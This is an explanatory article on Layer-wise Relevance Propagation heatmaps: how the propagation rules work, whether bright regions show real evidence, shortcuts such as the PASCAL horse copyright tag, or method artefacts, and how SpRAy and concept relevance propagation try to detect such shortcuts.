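# Whether Layer-wise Relevance Propagation Heatmaps Show Real Evidence or Learned Bias

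## What an LRP heatmap computes and what a bright pixel can mean

Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) is a method for explaining the output of a neural network, most often one that classifies images. It takes the score the network computed for a label, such as "horse", and divides it among the pixels of the image. Each pixel's share is called its relevance, and a heatmap shows the relevance of every pixel in colour. Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced the method in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015). It is now widely used in explainable AI, the field that tries to make the decisions of machine-learning systems understandable.

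The maps serve mainly to check what a classifier relies on. A hospital that buys one for scans wants to know whether the diagnoses rest on diseased tissue or on something else in the picture, such as a mark that one clinic's scanner leaves. Engineers also use the maps to find and correct faulty behaviour in vision models. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026), a paper on the mathematics of such methods, cites work of this kind and points out that a defect in the map can carry over into the correction.

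A bright region in an LRP heatmap may not show that the network has found real evidence, for two reasons. The map may misrepresent the network, so that the bright pixels had little to do with the score. Or the map may be accurate, but the network relies on something that isn't evidence for the label. Telling these cases apart requires some knowledge of how LRP computes relevance.

### From pixels to a score

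An image enters a network as a list of numbers and passes through layers of simple units called neurons. Neuron j takes the values xᵢ of the neurons below it, multiplies each by a weight wᵢⱼ, and adds up the products zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ together with a constant bⱼ. Training sets the weights and the constants. The neuron then applies a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which lets a positive sum through unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero:

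zⱼ = Σᵢ zᵢⱼ + bⱼ, xⱼ = max(0, zⱼ)

The last layer has one neuron per label, usually without a ReLU, and that neuron's value is the label's score, f(x). In the setting Bach and colleagues chose, a score above zero means the label applies.

LRP is designed to write the classifier's score for a label as a sum over the pixels, f(x) = Σₚ Rₚ, where a positive Rₚ counts as evidence for the label and a negative Rₚ as evidence against it. Older "sensitivity" methods instead measure how much the score would change if a pixel changed slightly. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difference with a photograph of a motor scooter. Sensitivity analysis marks stretches of empty street, where adding scooter-like shapes would raise the score, while LRP marks the scooter that the existing score comes from.

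### The backward pass

LRP runs through the network twice, once forwards and once backwards.

1. Feed the image through the network and store the value of every neuron.
2. Choose the label to explain, and set the relevance of its output neuron to the score f(x).
3. Split that relevance among the neurons of the layer below, using a formula called a propagation rule. Write Rᵢ←ⱼ for the amount that neuron i receives from neuron j.
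4. Add up what each neuron has received from all the neurons it feeds: Rᵢ = Σⱼ Rᵢ←ⱼ.
5. Repeat the splitting and adding, layer by layer, down to the pixels.

The amounts of relevance that a neuron passes to the layer below must add up to the relevance it had. This requirement, called conservation, keeps total relevance the same from layer to layer, so the pixel values sum to the output score.

Bach and colleagues stressed that conservation guarantees neither a unique map nor a meaningful one. Their counterexample divides a score in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. If two inputs contribute 3 and −1 to a score of 2, this method assigns them 1.5 and 0.5. These values still sum to 2, but the input that lowered the score now appears as evidence for the label. They defined LRP as a set of constraints that many formulas satisfy, so a heatmap depends on the choice of formula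 as well as on the network.

### The propagation rules

The plainest rule, known as LRP-0 or LRP-z, divides relevance in proportion to the signed contributions:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

An input that supplied half of a neuron's sum gets half of the neuron's relevance, and an input that worked against the sum gets a share with the opposite sign. The formula becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If two inputs contribute 5 and −4.99, the sum is 0.01, and they receive 500 times and −499 times the neuron's relevance.

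The epsilon rule tames this by adding a small constant ε to the size of the denominator:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ)) · Rⱼ

The constant swallows a little relevance at each step, and a very large ε would swallow all of it.

Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019) note in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* that using LRP-0 in every layer of a ReLU network produces the same map as "gradient × input", which multiplies each pixel's value by the slope of the score with respect to that pixel. At least for this rule, then, LRP differs less from sensitivity methods than the scooter example suggests. In deep networks the slopes also become very irregular, an effect called gradient shattering, and the maps turn into fine speckle that people find hard to use.

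A second family of rules treats positive and negative contributions separately. With zᵢⱼ⁺ and zᵢⱼ⁻ for the positive and negative parts of a contribution, and zⱼ⁺ and zⱼ⁻ for their sums, the alpha-beta rule is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (α · zᵢⱼ⁺ / zⱼ⁺ − β · zᵢⱼ⁻ / zⱼ⁻) · Rⱼ, with α − β = 1

(The 2015 paper gave β the opposite sign and wrote the condition as α + β = 1.) Setting α = 1 and β = 0 removes the negative part altogether. What remains is the alpha-1-beta-0 rule, or z-plus rule:

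Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₖ zₖⱼ⁺) · Rⱼ

*Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) describes using this rule in every hidden layer as a common default in computer vision. The rule has no parameter to tune and gives only positive relevance when the score is positive. A negative score flips the sign of the whole map.

Deep Taylor decomposition, which Samek and colleagues summarise, also provides a theoretical argument for the alpha-1-beta-0 rule. It treats a neuron's relevance as a function of its inputs, reduces only the inputs that contribute positively until the relevance is almost zero, and approximates the function linearly around that point. Each term of the approximation is the share of relevance that the rule gives to one input. The derivation assumes that a neuron's relevance is its activation times a positive constant, which holds only approximately below the top layers. Inputs with negative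 contributions receive no relevance because the method leaves them unchanged.

Kohlbrenner and colleagues took a photograph of a dog and a cat and computed maps for the labels "Bernese mountain dog" and "tiger cat" from the image classifier VGG-16. When they used an alpha-beta rule in every layer, the two maps highlighted nearly the same areas. The rule tends to highlight whatever activated long chains of neurons, and much the same features activate them whichever label is being explained.

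Practitioners responded by mixing rules. In the composite that Kohlbrenner and colleagues describe as current best practice, the rule depends on the layer:

- In the fully connected layers near the output, where every neuron feeds every neuron of the next layer, it is the epsilon rule with a very small ε, or LRP-0.
- In the convolutional layers below, which scan the image for local patterns, it is the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 or 2.
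- In the first layer or the first few layers, it is often the "flat" rule, which divides a neuron's relevance equally among all its inputs.

On the photograph of the dog and the cat, composite maps did differ by label, but their level of detail depended on how far up the network the flat rule extended. Without the flat rule, the cat's map showed the pattern of the fur. With the flat rule in the whole convolutional stack, it showed only a coarse patch over the animal. Because this difference comes from a setting of the method, neither map proves that the network relies on fur texture or responds to the animal as a whole.

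No theory determines the right setting for a given network. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports that the version with α = 2 and β = 1 worked well on CaffeNet, while α = 1 and β = 0 was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) still treats the rule for each layer as a design choice that the user has to justify. The rules above do not cover attention layers, so networks that have them require further choices.

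### Relevance that the map does not show

The constant bⱼ that a neuron adds to its sum has an unfortunate technical name: it is the neuron's "bias". It has nothing to do with learned bias in the ordinary sense, a trained network's reliance on the wrong features, which is the bias at issue in the reading of heatmaps. The bias parameter matters for a more modest reason. It contributes to the sum, so it takes a share of the relevance, and that share belongs to no pixel. For LRP-0, Bach and colleagues give the amount that reaches the inputs as

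Σᵢ Rᵢ←ⱼ = Rⱼ · (1 − bⱼ / zⱼ)

If the inputs contribute 3 and the bias adds 1, the sum is 4 and a quarter of the relevance goes to the bias. If the bias is −1, the sum is 2 and the inputs receive one and a half times the neuron's relevance. Unless one spreads the missing or surplus relevance over the inputs, the pixel values add up to the score only approximately. *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, a later chapter by Samek, Arras and colleagues, including some of LRP's developers, therefore uses an "approximately equal" sign for conservation.

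Bach and colleagues drew their heatmaps by dividing each pixel's relevance by the largest absolute value in the same image. Brightness therefore shows only how relevant a pixel is compared with others in that image. The most relevant pixel gets full colour whether the network's score was high or barely above zero. They found this scaling convenient for locating evidence, but warned that it can amplify what would otherwise pass as noise when the label is absent from the image. Scaling a whole set of images by one common maximum avoids the problem.

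### A network with two pixels

A network small enough to work through by hand shows how much the rule can matter. It has two pixels, with values x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, two hidden neurons, one output and no bias parameters:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) = 3

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) = 1

f = h₁ − h₂ = 2

LRP-0 splits the output neuron's relevance of 2 in proportion to the contributions it received, which were 3 from h₁ and −1 from h₂. So h₁ gets (3/2) · 2 = 3 and h₂ gets (−1/2) · 2 = −1. The rule then splits h₁'s relevance in the proportion 2 to 1, so x₁ gets 2 and x₂ gets 1. Neuron h₂ received 2 from x₁ and −1 from x₂, which sum to 1. From its relevance of −1, x₁ gets 2 · (−1) = −2 and x₂ gets (−1) · (−1) = 1. The total relevance is 2 − 2 = 0 for x₁ and 1 + 1 = 2 for x₂.

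The alpha-1-beta-0 rule distributes relevance only through positive contributions. Only h₁ contributed positively to the output, so it receives the full relevance of 2 and h₂ receives none. Neuron h₁ again divides its relevance 2 to 1, giving 4/3 to pixel x₁ and 2/3 to x₂.

Both maps obey conservation, but they disagree about which pixel matters more. This network is simple enough to check directly. When x₁ > x₂ > 0, the output is (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2·x₂. Small changes to x₁ have no effect because they change both hidden neurons equally. Setting a pixel to zero is a cruder test. Without x₁, the hidden values are 1 and 0, and the output falls from 2 to 1. Without x₂, they are 2 and 2, and the output falls to 0.

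| | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 in both layers | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Epsilon rule in both layers, ε = 1 | 1/3 | 5/6 | 7/6 |
| Composite: LRP-0 above, alpha-1-beta-0 below | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Alpha-1-beta-0 in both layers | 4/3 | 2/3 | 2 |
| Slope of the output | 0 | 2 | |
| Fall in output when the pixel is set to zero | 1 | 2 | |

Pixel x₂ matters more than x₁ by both slope and deletion, but the alpha-1-beta-0 rule wrongly ranks x₁ higher. Pixel x₁ supplied most of the activation of the neuron that raised the score, but it also activated the neuron that lowered it, and the rule counts only the first contribution. The result is arguably a true account of which pixel fed the supporting neuron, but hardly anyone reads a heatmap that way.

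LRP-0 does better, but its result is still open to dispute. It gives x₁ no relevance, which matches the slope, yet deleting x₁ halves the output. The composite produces a tie. A hand-built example can show only that such errors are possible. Experiments are needed to measure how often they occur in networks with millions of weights.

### Five readings of a bright pixel

Suppose a network has labelled a photograph "boat" and some region of the heatmap is bright.

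The simplest reading is that the region is real evidence and the network uses it. In this case, the bright pixels show the boat's hull, and boats have hulls wherever the photograph comes from.

The bright pixels in a heatmap for "boat" might be on the water instead of the boat. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) compared a deep network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model that uses statistics of small image patches. Their average precision on boats was similar, at 77% for the network and 71% for the older model. But LRP put most of the network's relevance on the boat and most of the older model's relevance on the water below it, and averages over many boat pictures showed the same pattern. Water is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. It fails for a boat in a dry dock, for example. A model that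 relies on a shortcut is called a "Clever Hans" predictor, after a horse that seemed to do sums but was responding to its questioner's body language. The best-known case in image classification is a model that recognised horses by a copyright tag.

In a third case, the network uses the bright region even though the region has no statistical link to the label. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give a medical example. A disease depends on blood pressure and not on age, but normal blood pressure varies with age. A good model needs the patient's age to judge whether a reading is high, so age improves the prediction even though age alone does not predict the disease. An input like this, called a suppressor, helps the network cancel noise in other inputs. They suggest that lighting or weather could be suppressors in photographs. A patch of sky might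 be bright in the boat's heatmap because the network uses it to correct the colour of the hull.

The fourth reading is that a bright pixel reflects a feature left over from pre-training, the network's earlier training on another task. Developers often start with a network that has already been pre-trained, usually to classify everyday photographs, and adapt it to their own task. Neurons that learned to recognise faces may survive the adaptation and respond to a sailor on deck, making the sailor's face bright in the heatmap. The new score may depend on that feature, or the feature may only activate neurons that the new task hardly needs.

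Finally, the brightness may be an artefact of the method, a pattern that the propagation rule produced and the decision did not depend on. The high relevance of x₁ in the two-pixel network is partly such an artefact. In real images, highlighted outlines and other eye-catching details are often suspected of being artefacts. Haufe and colleagues report that explanation maps often resemble the output of a simple edge detector. They cite a controlled study in which several methods favoured certain conspicuous image features regardless of whether those features were informative, were nuisances, or had never appeared in training.

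These readings can overlap. A feature from pre-training can also be a shortcut, and an artefact can fall on real evidence, since a rule that brightens edges will brighten the edges of hulls. They still call for different responses. A shortcut is a reason to change the training data or the model, while an artefact is a reason to change only the propagation rule. A suppressor should be kept, because removing it would make a good model worse.

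### Faithfulness and correctness about the world

Two standards distinguish these cases. A heatmap is faithful if it matches what the network's output depends on. Samek, Arras and colleagues treat faithfulness as the minimum and call an explanation "useless" if it fails to highlight the features the model uses. A heatmap is correct about the world if it matches the pixels that carry information about the true label. Haufe and colleagues state a formal condition necessary for this, the statistical association property. A method has this property if every feature it marks as important is statistically associated with what the model is meant to predict.

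A map can meet either standard without the other. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) showed this in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* using Shapley values, another way of dividing a model's output among its inputs. An input's Shapley value is the average change in output when it is added, taken over all the orders in which the inputs could be added. For the two-pixel network, with zero standing for an absent pixel, it is 1/2 for x₁ and 3/2 for x₂. The method has to assume something about the inputs not yet added. One version fills them in independently of the inputs already added, while the other uses values that those inputs make likely.

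Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on health-survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but they deliberately left out body mass index. The version that breaks the links between correlated inputs gave body mass index no importance, which is true to the model. The version that keeps those links gave it some importance because it is correlated with inputs the model did use, which is true to the data. Which version worked better depended on the task. The values true to the model worked better for loan applicants who wanted to lower the risk that a given model assigned to them. The values true to the data recovered more of the 40 genes, out of 1,000, that determined a simulated drug response.

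LRP cannot distinguish real evidence from learned bias, because it uses only the weights and the neuron values for a single image, without the training data or the correct labels. Suppose two hospitals train the same two-pixel network. In the first hospital, x₂ shows a tumour, and in the second it shows a stamp that the clinic puts on the scans of cancer patients. If the pixel values are the same, LRP-0 returns (0, 2) in both hospitals. Both maps are equally faithful to the network, but only the first highlights a sign of disease. A better propagation rule would not help, because no rule uses the data that would distinguish the two cases.

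| Reading of the bright pixel | Does the output depend on it? | Does it carry information about the true label? |
|---|---|---|
| Real evidence | Yes | Yes |
| Shortcut | Yes | In the training data, but not in general |
| Suppressor | Yes | Not by itself |
| Carried over from pre-training | Perhaps | Perhaps |
| Method artefact | No, or much less than its brightness suggests | Perhaps, by coincidence |

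A faithfulness test can expose an artefact, but it cannot distinguish real evidence from a shortcut or a suppressor, because the output depends on all three. Haufe and colleagues point out that deleting a suppressor makes the model's predictions worse, so a map that highlights one passes the usual faithfulness test, and a reader may conclude that the region carries information about the label. They give the example of a hiring model that puts weight on a protected attribute such as sex. The model may be exploiting the attribute or using it to remove the attribute's influence from other inputs, and a relevance value does not show which.

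Testing whether a heatmap is correct about the world can identify suppressors if someone knows which pixels are informative. Shortcuts are harder to detect because they do carry information about the label within the training data, as the stamp does about cancer in that hospital's records. Detecting them requires data from elsewhere or knowledge of how the images were produced. Neither standard can be used to tell whether a feature came from pre-training, which requires comparing networks with different training histories.

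Knowing which pixels are informative also does not settle whether a map is faithful. *AttributionLab* (2023) points out that a model with 100% accuracy on a dataset may not have learned the true labelling rule, since several rules may fit the same data. If a map then misses the pixels that define the label, either the map or the network could be at fault. The paper's remedy is to design the network as well as the data, so that the correct attribution is known from the start.

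### Maps that look sensible and maps that look wrong

People usually judge heatmaps by eye, so they are judging plausibility, which *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines as how convincing an explanation is to humans. It also warns that plausibility and faithfulness don't always go together, and that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome. The paper deals with language systems, but the warning applies to heatmaps too.

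We would expect a sensible-looking map, with the boat bright and everything else dark, if the network recognises boats. We would also expect it if the rule used to compute the map brightens prominent outlines, whatever the network relies on, because the boat has the most prominent outline in the picture.

This has affected the development of LRP. Kohlbrenner and colleagues remark that the composite had become best practice based on human observation alone, and they set out to measure its benefits by the share of positive relevance that falls inside a box drawn around the object. This test is fair only if the network bases its decision on the object, as they acknowledged. To check this, they covered either the object or its surroundings with average colour, and covering the object lowered the network's score more. The result supports their assumption for the networks and datasets as a whole,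 but it does not show that the network relied on the object in any particular image. If a network did rely on the background, a faithful map would score badly on this test.

Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, apply this objection to all tests that reward maps for highlighting the object. They cite image classifiers that failed to recognise a cow on a beach and that labelled an empty green landscape "herd of sheep". A faithful map of the second mistake has to highlight the grass, since the image contains no sheep. They also question the complaint that maps for different labels look alike. An ordinary classifier detects an image's features in much the same way for every label and combines them only in the last layer, so some of the similarity may accurately reflect how the network works.

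A map that looks wrong is no easier to interpret. Brightness on the water might correctly expose a shortcut, but it might equally come from a suppressor or an artefact. Haufe and colleagues add that the network may have found a real pattern that experts do not yet know, in which case a specialist who rejects the map rejects a correct explanation. They therefore regard human judgement as insufficient on its own, whether experts mark the relevant regions in advance or grade the maps afterwards. They also cite a growing number of studies in which explanations did not improve the joint performance of people and AI systems, and in which the trust that explanations induced was unrelated to how well the system performed.

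Experiments can show more than inspection can, but nobody can directly observe what a network based its decision on, as the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) explains for language models. Researchers therefore measure faithfulness through proxies, which rest on different assumptions and whose results can vary with the task and the model. The thesis calls validating faithfulness an open problem. The most informative experiments are those in which the researchers knew part of the answer beforehand, because they had found a give-away feature in the photographs, scrambled the network themselves or built the images.

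## Horse photographs with a copyright tag

PASCAL VOC 2007 is a set of 9,963 photographs that researchers have long used to compare image classifiers. The task is to tell whether a picture contains a horse, a boat, a sofa or any of 17 other kinds of object. About a fifth of the horse pictures come from the same horse-themed online collection and have a copyright tag at the bottom or bottom left. The tag went unnoticed for almost a decade, until LRP heatmaps of one classifier highlighted the corner where it appears.

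### Two classifiers with nearly the same score

Bach and colleagues found the tag in the same comparison as the boat example. Their older model, the Fisher vector classifier, measures how small patches of the picture deviate from a set of typical patterns. It does this separately for the whole picture and for seven parts of it, such as the lower-left quarter, and a linear classifier then combines the results in a weighted sum. Their deep network had been pre-trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

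Average precision is high when a classifier ranks the pictures containing an object above the rest. Over all 20 labels, the network scored 72.1% and the Fisher vector classifier 60.0%. On horses they were almost level, at 81.6% and 80.5%. Yet LRP put the network's relevance on the horse and nearly all of the Fisher vector classifier's relevance in the bottom-left corner of the picture. The Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps showed the same bright corner when averaged over many horse pictures.

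To compare labels systematically, they used the boxes that human annotators had drawn around each object, and computed an outside-inside relevance ratio:

μ = (average positive relevance per pixel outside the box) / (average positive relevance per pixel inside the box)

A value of 1 means that the surroundings are as bright, on average per pixel, as the object. The Fisher vector classifier generally had the higher ratio. Its ratio was highest for boats and aeroplanes, where it relied on water and sky. It was also high for chairs, sofas, dining tables and potted plants, which often appear in the same room. The ratio was low for bicycles, cars and motorbikes, presumably because a street does not help to tell these three apart.

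The ratio is a rough guide. A box around a climbing aeroplane contains a good deal of sky, and a high value may reflect sensible use of context, such as rails under a train. The ratio also depends on faithful heatmaps, and the team computed the two sets of maps with different rules. They used the epsilon rule for the Fisher vector classifier, with the flat rule for the last step down to the pixels, and the alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1 for the network. Some of the contrast between the maps could therefore come from the difference in rules.

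### Removing the tag and adding it

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, edited the photographs. They took a horse picture that the Fisher vector classifier had recognised and removed the tag. They also placed a sports car on a green meadow and made a second copy with the tag added. The classifier's answers followed the tag:

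| Picture | With the tag | Without the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | "Horse" | Not "horse" |
| Sports car on a meadow | "Horse" | Not "horse" |

Removing the tag from the horse picture eliminated the bright patch in the corner and left the rest of the heatmap unchanged. The deep network's score and heatmap hardly changed. This makes the network a useful control, because the edit evidently did not damage the picture in a way that would make any classifier miss the horse.

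These edits established the claim, which the heatmap could not have done alone. A bright corner might have been an artefact of the method, in which case removing the tag would have left the answer unchanged. The car picture is the stronger test because it contained no horse and the researchers had added only the tag, whereas deleting part of a picture can lower a score for many reasons. They still needed two further facts to call the tag a shortcut. Inspection of the dataset showed that such tags appear distinctively on horse pictures, so the tag was not a suppressor, and a copyright tag is not part of a horse. The heatmap showed the researchers where to look, which nobody had worked out in years of using the dataset.

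A few edited pictures are little evidence of how the classifier behaves in general, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also split the horse test pictures by whether they had the tag. The Fisher vector classifier recognised a much larger share of the tagged pictures than of the untagged ones, while the network did about equally well on both. This comparison is weaker evidence than editing the pictures, since the tagged ones come from one source and may differ in other ways, but it covers the whole test set.

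The tag can't explain everything the classifier does. Four fifths of the horse pictures have no tag, and a model that recognised only the tagged ones could not reach an average precision of 80%. Many of the untagged pictures show riding tournaments, and in those the heatmaps highlighted the hurdles.

It is less clear why the deep network did not rely on the copyright tag. Bach and colleagues credited its depth and its training on many labels at once. Lapuschkin and colleagues add that the Fisher vector classifier records parts of the picture separately, which makes it easy to learn a mark that always appears in the same place. They also point out that ImageNet has labels such as "sorrel" and "zebra", so the network had learned to recognize horse-like animals before it was trained on PASCAL pictures. Pre-training can also pass on shortcuts, however. The two models were also trained on different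 photographs, so the comparison does not isolate any one of these causes.

### Sorting the heatmaps of a whole dataset

Someone had to look at individual heatmaps to find the tag, which is slow and depends on picking the right pictures. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore proposed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the heatmaps into groups so that a person need only look at a few from each. It works as follows:

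1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every picture with a given label.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size. The team used 20 × 20 cells and added up the relevance in each cell. Grids from 5 × 5 to 50 × 50 gave similar results.
3. Link each heatmap to those most similar to it, and look for groups with many links inside them and few between them. This is spectral clustering.
4. Estimate how many groups there are, and pick out the labels for which the groups are unusually distinct.
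5. Inspect examples from each group, usually with a plot in which similar heatmaps lie close together.

The third and fourth steps rest on a piece of linear algebra. Let wᵢⱼ be 1 if heatmaps i and j are linked and 0 if they are not, and let W be the table of these values. Let D be a diagonal table holding the number of links of each heatmap. The matrix L = D − W, called the graph Laplacian, has one eigenvalue of zero for every group that is completely cut off from the others. Real groups usually have a few links between them, so the analyst looks for several eigenvalues close to zero followed by a jump, the eigengap. (For the PASCAL pictures, the team used a normalised version of L, which allows comparisons between labels with different numbers of pictures.)

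For the Fisher vector classifier and the label "horse", the analysis sorted the heatmaps into four groups. In one, the relevance lay on a horse and rider, and in another on hurdles and other riding equipment. The other two contained tagged pictures, one in portrait format and the other in landscape. No such division appeared when the team clustered the photographs themselves or the deep network's heatmaps, so the groups reflected something about this particular classifier. Because the method did not name the groups, a person had to look at the pictures to recognise the tag and to see that two of the groups showed the same shortcut in differently shaped pictures.

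The tag was already known by then, so the label "aeroplane" in the deep network was a better test of SpRAy. The eigenvalues suggested several distinct groups, and in one small group the relevance lay along the top and bottom edges of the picture. The network accepts only square inputs, so the team's software had filled out each photograph by repeating its border pixels. Aeroplanes are mostly photographed against the sky, so this padding produced smooth blue strips. The researchers had earlier checked heatmaps for all 20 labels by hand without noticing this.

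They tested the suspicion by filling out the pictures in other ways, with a mirror image of the photograph, a plain random colour, sky blue or random noise, and by cropping them to a square. On pictures of aeroplanes, every alternative lowered the average score for "aeroplane". Noise lowered it most, and sky blue much less than random colours. On pictures without aeroplanes, plain strips of a suitable colour raised the score. As with the horses, the edits confirmed a shortcut that a heatmap had suggested. The network had learned to associate smooth, sky-like edges with aeroplanes, although Lapuschkin and colleagues add that it did not depend mainly on them.

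*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) extends SpRAy by plotting the coordinates computed during spectral clustering, which makes the groups easier to see in large datasets. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) applies SpRAy to brain scans.

### A re-test with very small groups

In the horse pictures, the tag was common enough to form clear groups. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested SpRAy on a harder task: separating pictures with a known shortcut feature from those without it when one of the two groups is tiny. Methods for repairing a biased network often need to know which pictures have the feature.

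They used five datasets, each with two labels:

- Squares contains synthetic images. The label depends on the brightness of a small square, and the shortcut is the brightness of the background.
- CelebA Smiling contains portraits of celebrities, smiling or not. The shortcut is the opacity of a watermark that the researchers added in one corner.
- CelebA Blond uses the same portraits with hair colour as the label and the person's sex as the shortcut.
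- Camelyon17 contains microscope images of tissue with and without breast cancer metastases. The shortcut is a colour cast that differs between two hospitals.
- Follicles contains microscope images of ovarian follicles at two stages of growth. The label should depend on the layers of cells, but size is a natural shortcut.

For the first four, they drew 1,000 images in two versions. In the symmetric version, the shortcut matched the label in 98% of cases, with 10 exceptions among the 500 images of each class. In the asymmetric version, one class had 10 exceptions and the other was evenly split. They trained a ResNet-18, a common image network, from scratch on each version. Follicles was too small to resample, so they used it unchanged.

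The published group sizes and accuracies allow one to work out how many of the exceptions the analysis recovered:

| Dataset | Symmetric version, first and second class | Asymmetric version, class with exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | 10 of 10; 9 of 10, plus 2 wrong images | 9 of 10 |
| CelebA Smiling | 6 of 10, plus 24 wrong images; 7 of 10, plus 5 wrong images | No usable groups |
| CelebA Blond | No usable groups | No usable groups |
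| Camelyon17 | No usable groups; 8 of 10, plus 3 wrong images | 9 of 10, plus 2 wrong images |

Group size is evidently not the only difficulty. On Follicles, where even the smallest group had over 100 images, between 63% and 97% of the images in each recovered group belonged there. In the asymmetric version of Camelyon17, the analysis did worse on the evenly split class than on the class with 10 exceptions. Only 71% and 65% of the images in the evenly split class's two groups were correct.

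The failure on CelebA Blond may reflect the network more than a flaw in SpRAy. SpRAy groups images by what the network uses, and this network relied on the person's sex less heavily than the other networks relied on their shortcuts. SpRAy often grouped the images by background colour, which may have been a second, accidental shortcut, but Delzer and Bender had no labels for background colour and could not check. Similarly, a black bar across a few of the Camelyon17 images led SpRAy to group them together and hid the colour cast.

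That explanation does not work for CelebA Smiling. On a balanced test set, the network trained on the symmetric version classified 51.3% of the images correctly, barely better than guessing, and only 7.3% in the worst of the four groups. The network trained on the asymmetric version classified 1.0% correctly in its worst group. Both networks clearly depended on the watermark, yet in one case the analysis mixed most of the exceptions it found with wrong images, and in the other it found nothing usable. This surprised Delzer and Bender because a watermark was the main example in the original paper. They suggest that a tag that is either present or absent is easier to detect than one that is always present and varies in opacity.

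Even the successes took a lot of manual work. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable groups, so Delzer and Bender drew the boundaries by hand on plots. They also tried many settings, the most important of which was the network layer that they took the relevance values from. An intermediate layer worked better than one near the output for Squares, while later layers worked better for the other datasets. They doubt that someone who did not already know the shortcut could have reproduced all of their results. They also found that sensible-looking heatmaps did not necessarily lead to good groups, and that poor-looking heatmaps often led to good groups on Squares.

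Unlike the 2019 study, the re-test uses concept relevance propagation, an extension of LRP, and usually computes relevance for hidden layers instead of pixels. It therefore tests SpRAy as people now use it more than it tests pixel heatmaps.

### Where the network looks and what it sees there

The heatmaps of the horse photographs were easy to interpret because the corner with the copyright tag contained little else. Usually a highlighted region has a colour, a texture and a shape, and the heatmap does not show which of these the classifier used.

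For sheep, for example, Bach and colleagues found that the Fisher vector classifier, with an average precision of 50% on this label, put relevance on the woolly inside of the animal and on the grass, while the network, at 74%, put it on the animal's outline. They concluded that the Fisher vector classifier used the texture of wool and the network used the shape of the sheep. This is a plausible interpretation of where the relevance fell, but they did not test it by, say, giving another animal a woolly coat. The outside-inside ratio does not help test it either, because wool is inside the box, so the ratio was low for sheep even with the Fisher vector classifier.

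Concept relevance propagation (CRP) tries to fill this gap by computing a separate heatmap for each feature that the network has learned. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, in *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*, adapted it to networks that locate objects in a picture. The method starts with an ordinary LRP backward pass. At a chosen hidden layer, it keeps the relevance of one channel, a set of neurons that look for the same pattern at different positions, and sets the rest to zero:

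Rᵢ←ⱼ = δⱼ · (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ, with δⱼ = 1 for the chosen neurons and 0 for all others

The pass then continues to the pixels as usual. To find out what the channel responds to, the researchers collect the pictures in which it received the most relevance and crop them to the relevant parts. If the crops all show, for instance, the spotted skin of giraffes, they call the channel a detector of that pattern. In one example, a network outlining a horse used a channel for vertical bars, and that channel's heatmap highlighted a hurdle. An ordinary heatmap would have shown only that the hurdle mattered.

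Dreyer and colleagues also gave each channel a context score, the share of its positive relevance that falls outside the object's bounding box, averaged over several pictures. The score depends on the object because a channel can respond to the background in some pictures and to the object itself in others. One channel for wavy textures responded to the water around boats, but also to birds' feathers and blankets on beds.

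To check these context scores, they replaced the backgrounds with noise or plain colours, or blended them in, and measured how much each channel's relevance changed. These changes had a correlation of 0.69 with the scores. Scores based on a channel's activation instead of its relevance correlated almost as well (0.65) but greatly overestimated the use of background. The check is partly circular because the context scores and the changes in relevance come from the same relevance calculation.

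Their edits are more convincing because the researchers measured how the network's output changed. The object detector YOLOv6 seemed to use dog features to find frisbees. When the researchers painted the dog out of a picture, the detector missed the frisbee. They then left the pictures unchanged and switched off the network's dog channels. The frisbee score fell by about 6% when there was a dog in the picture and did not change significantly when there was none. This is a much smaller effect than missing the frisbee, perhaps because the dog also affected the detector through other channels, or because painting it out changed something else in the picture.

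Surfboards gave a similar result. In the training data, 97% of pictures with a surfboard also contained a person, while only 5% of pictures with a person contained a surfboard. Switching off person channels lowered the score for surfboards more than switching off surfboard channels lowered the score for people. In some pictures, switching off three background channels made the detector miss the surfboard.

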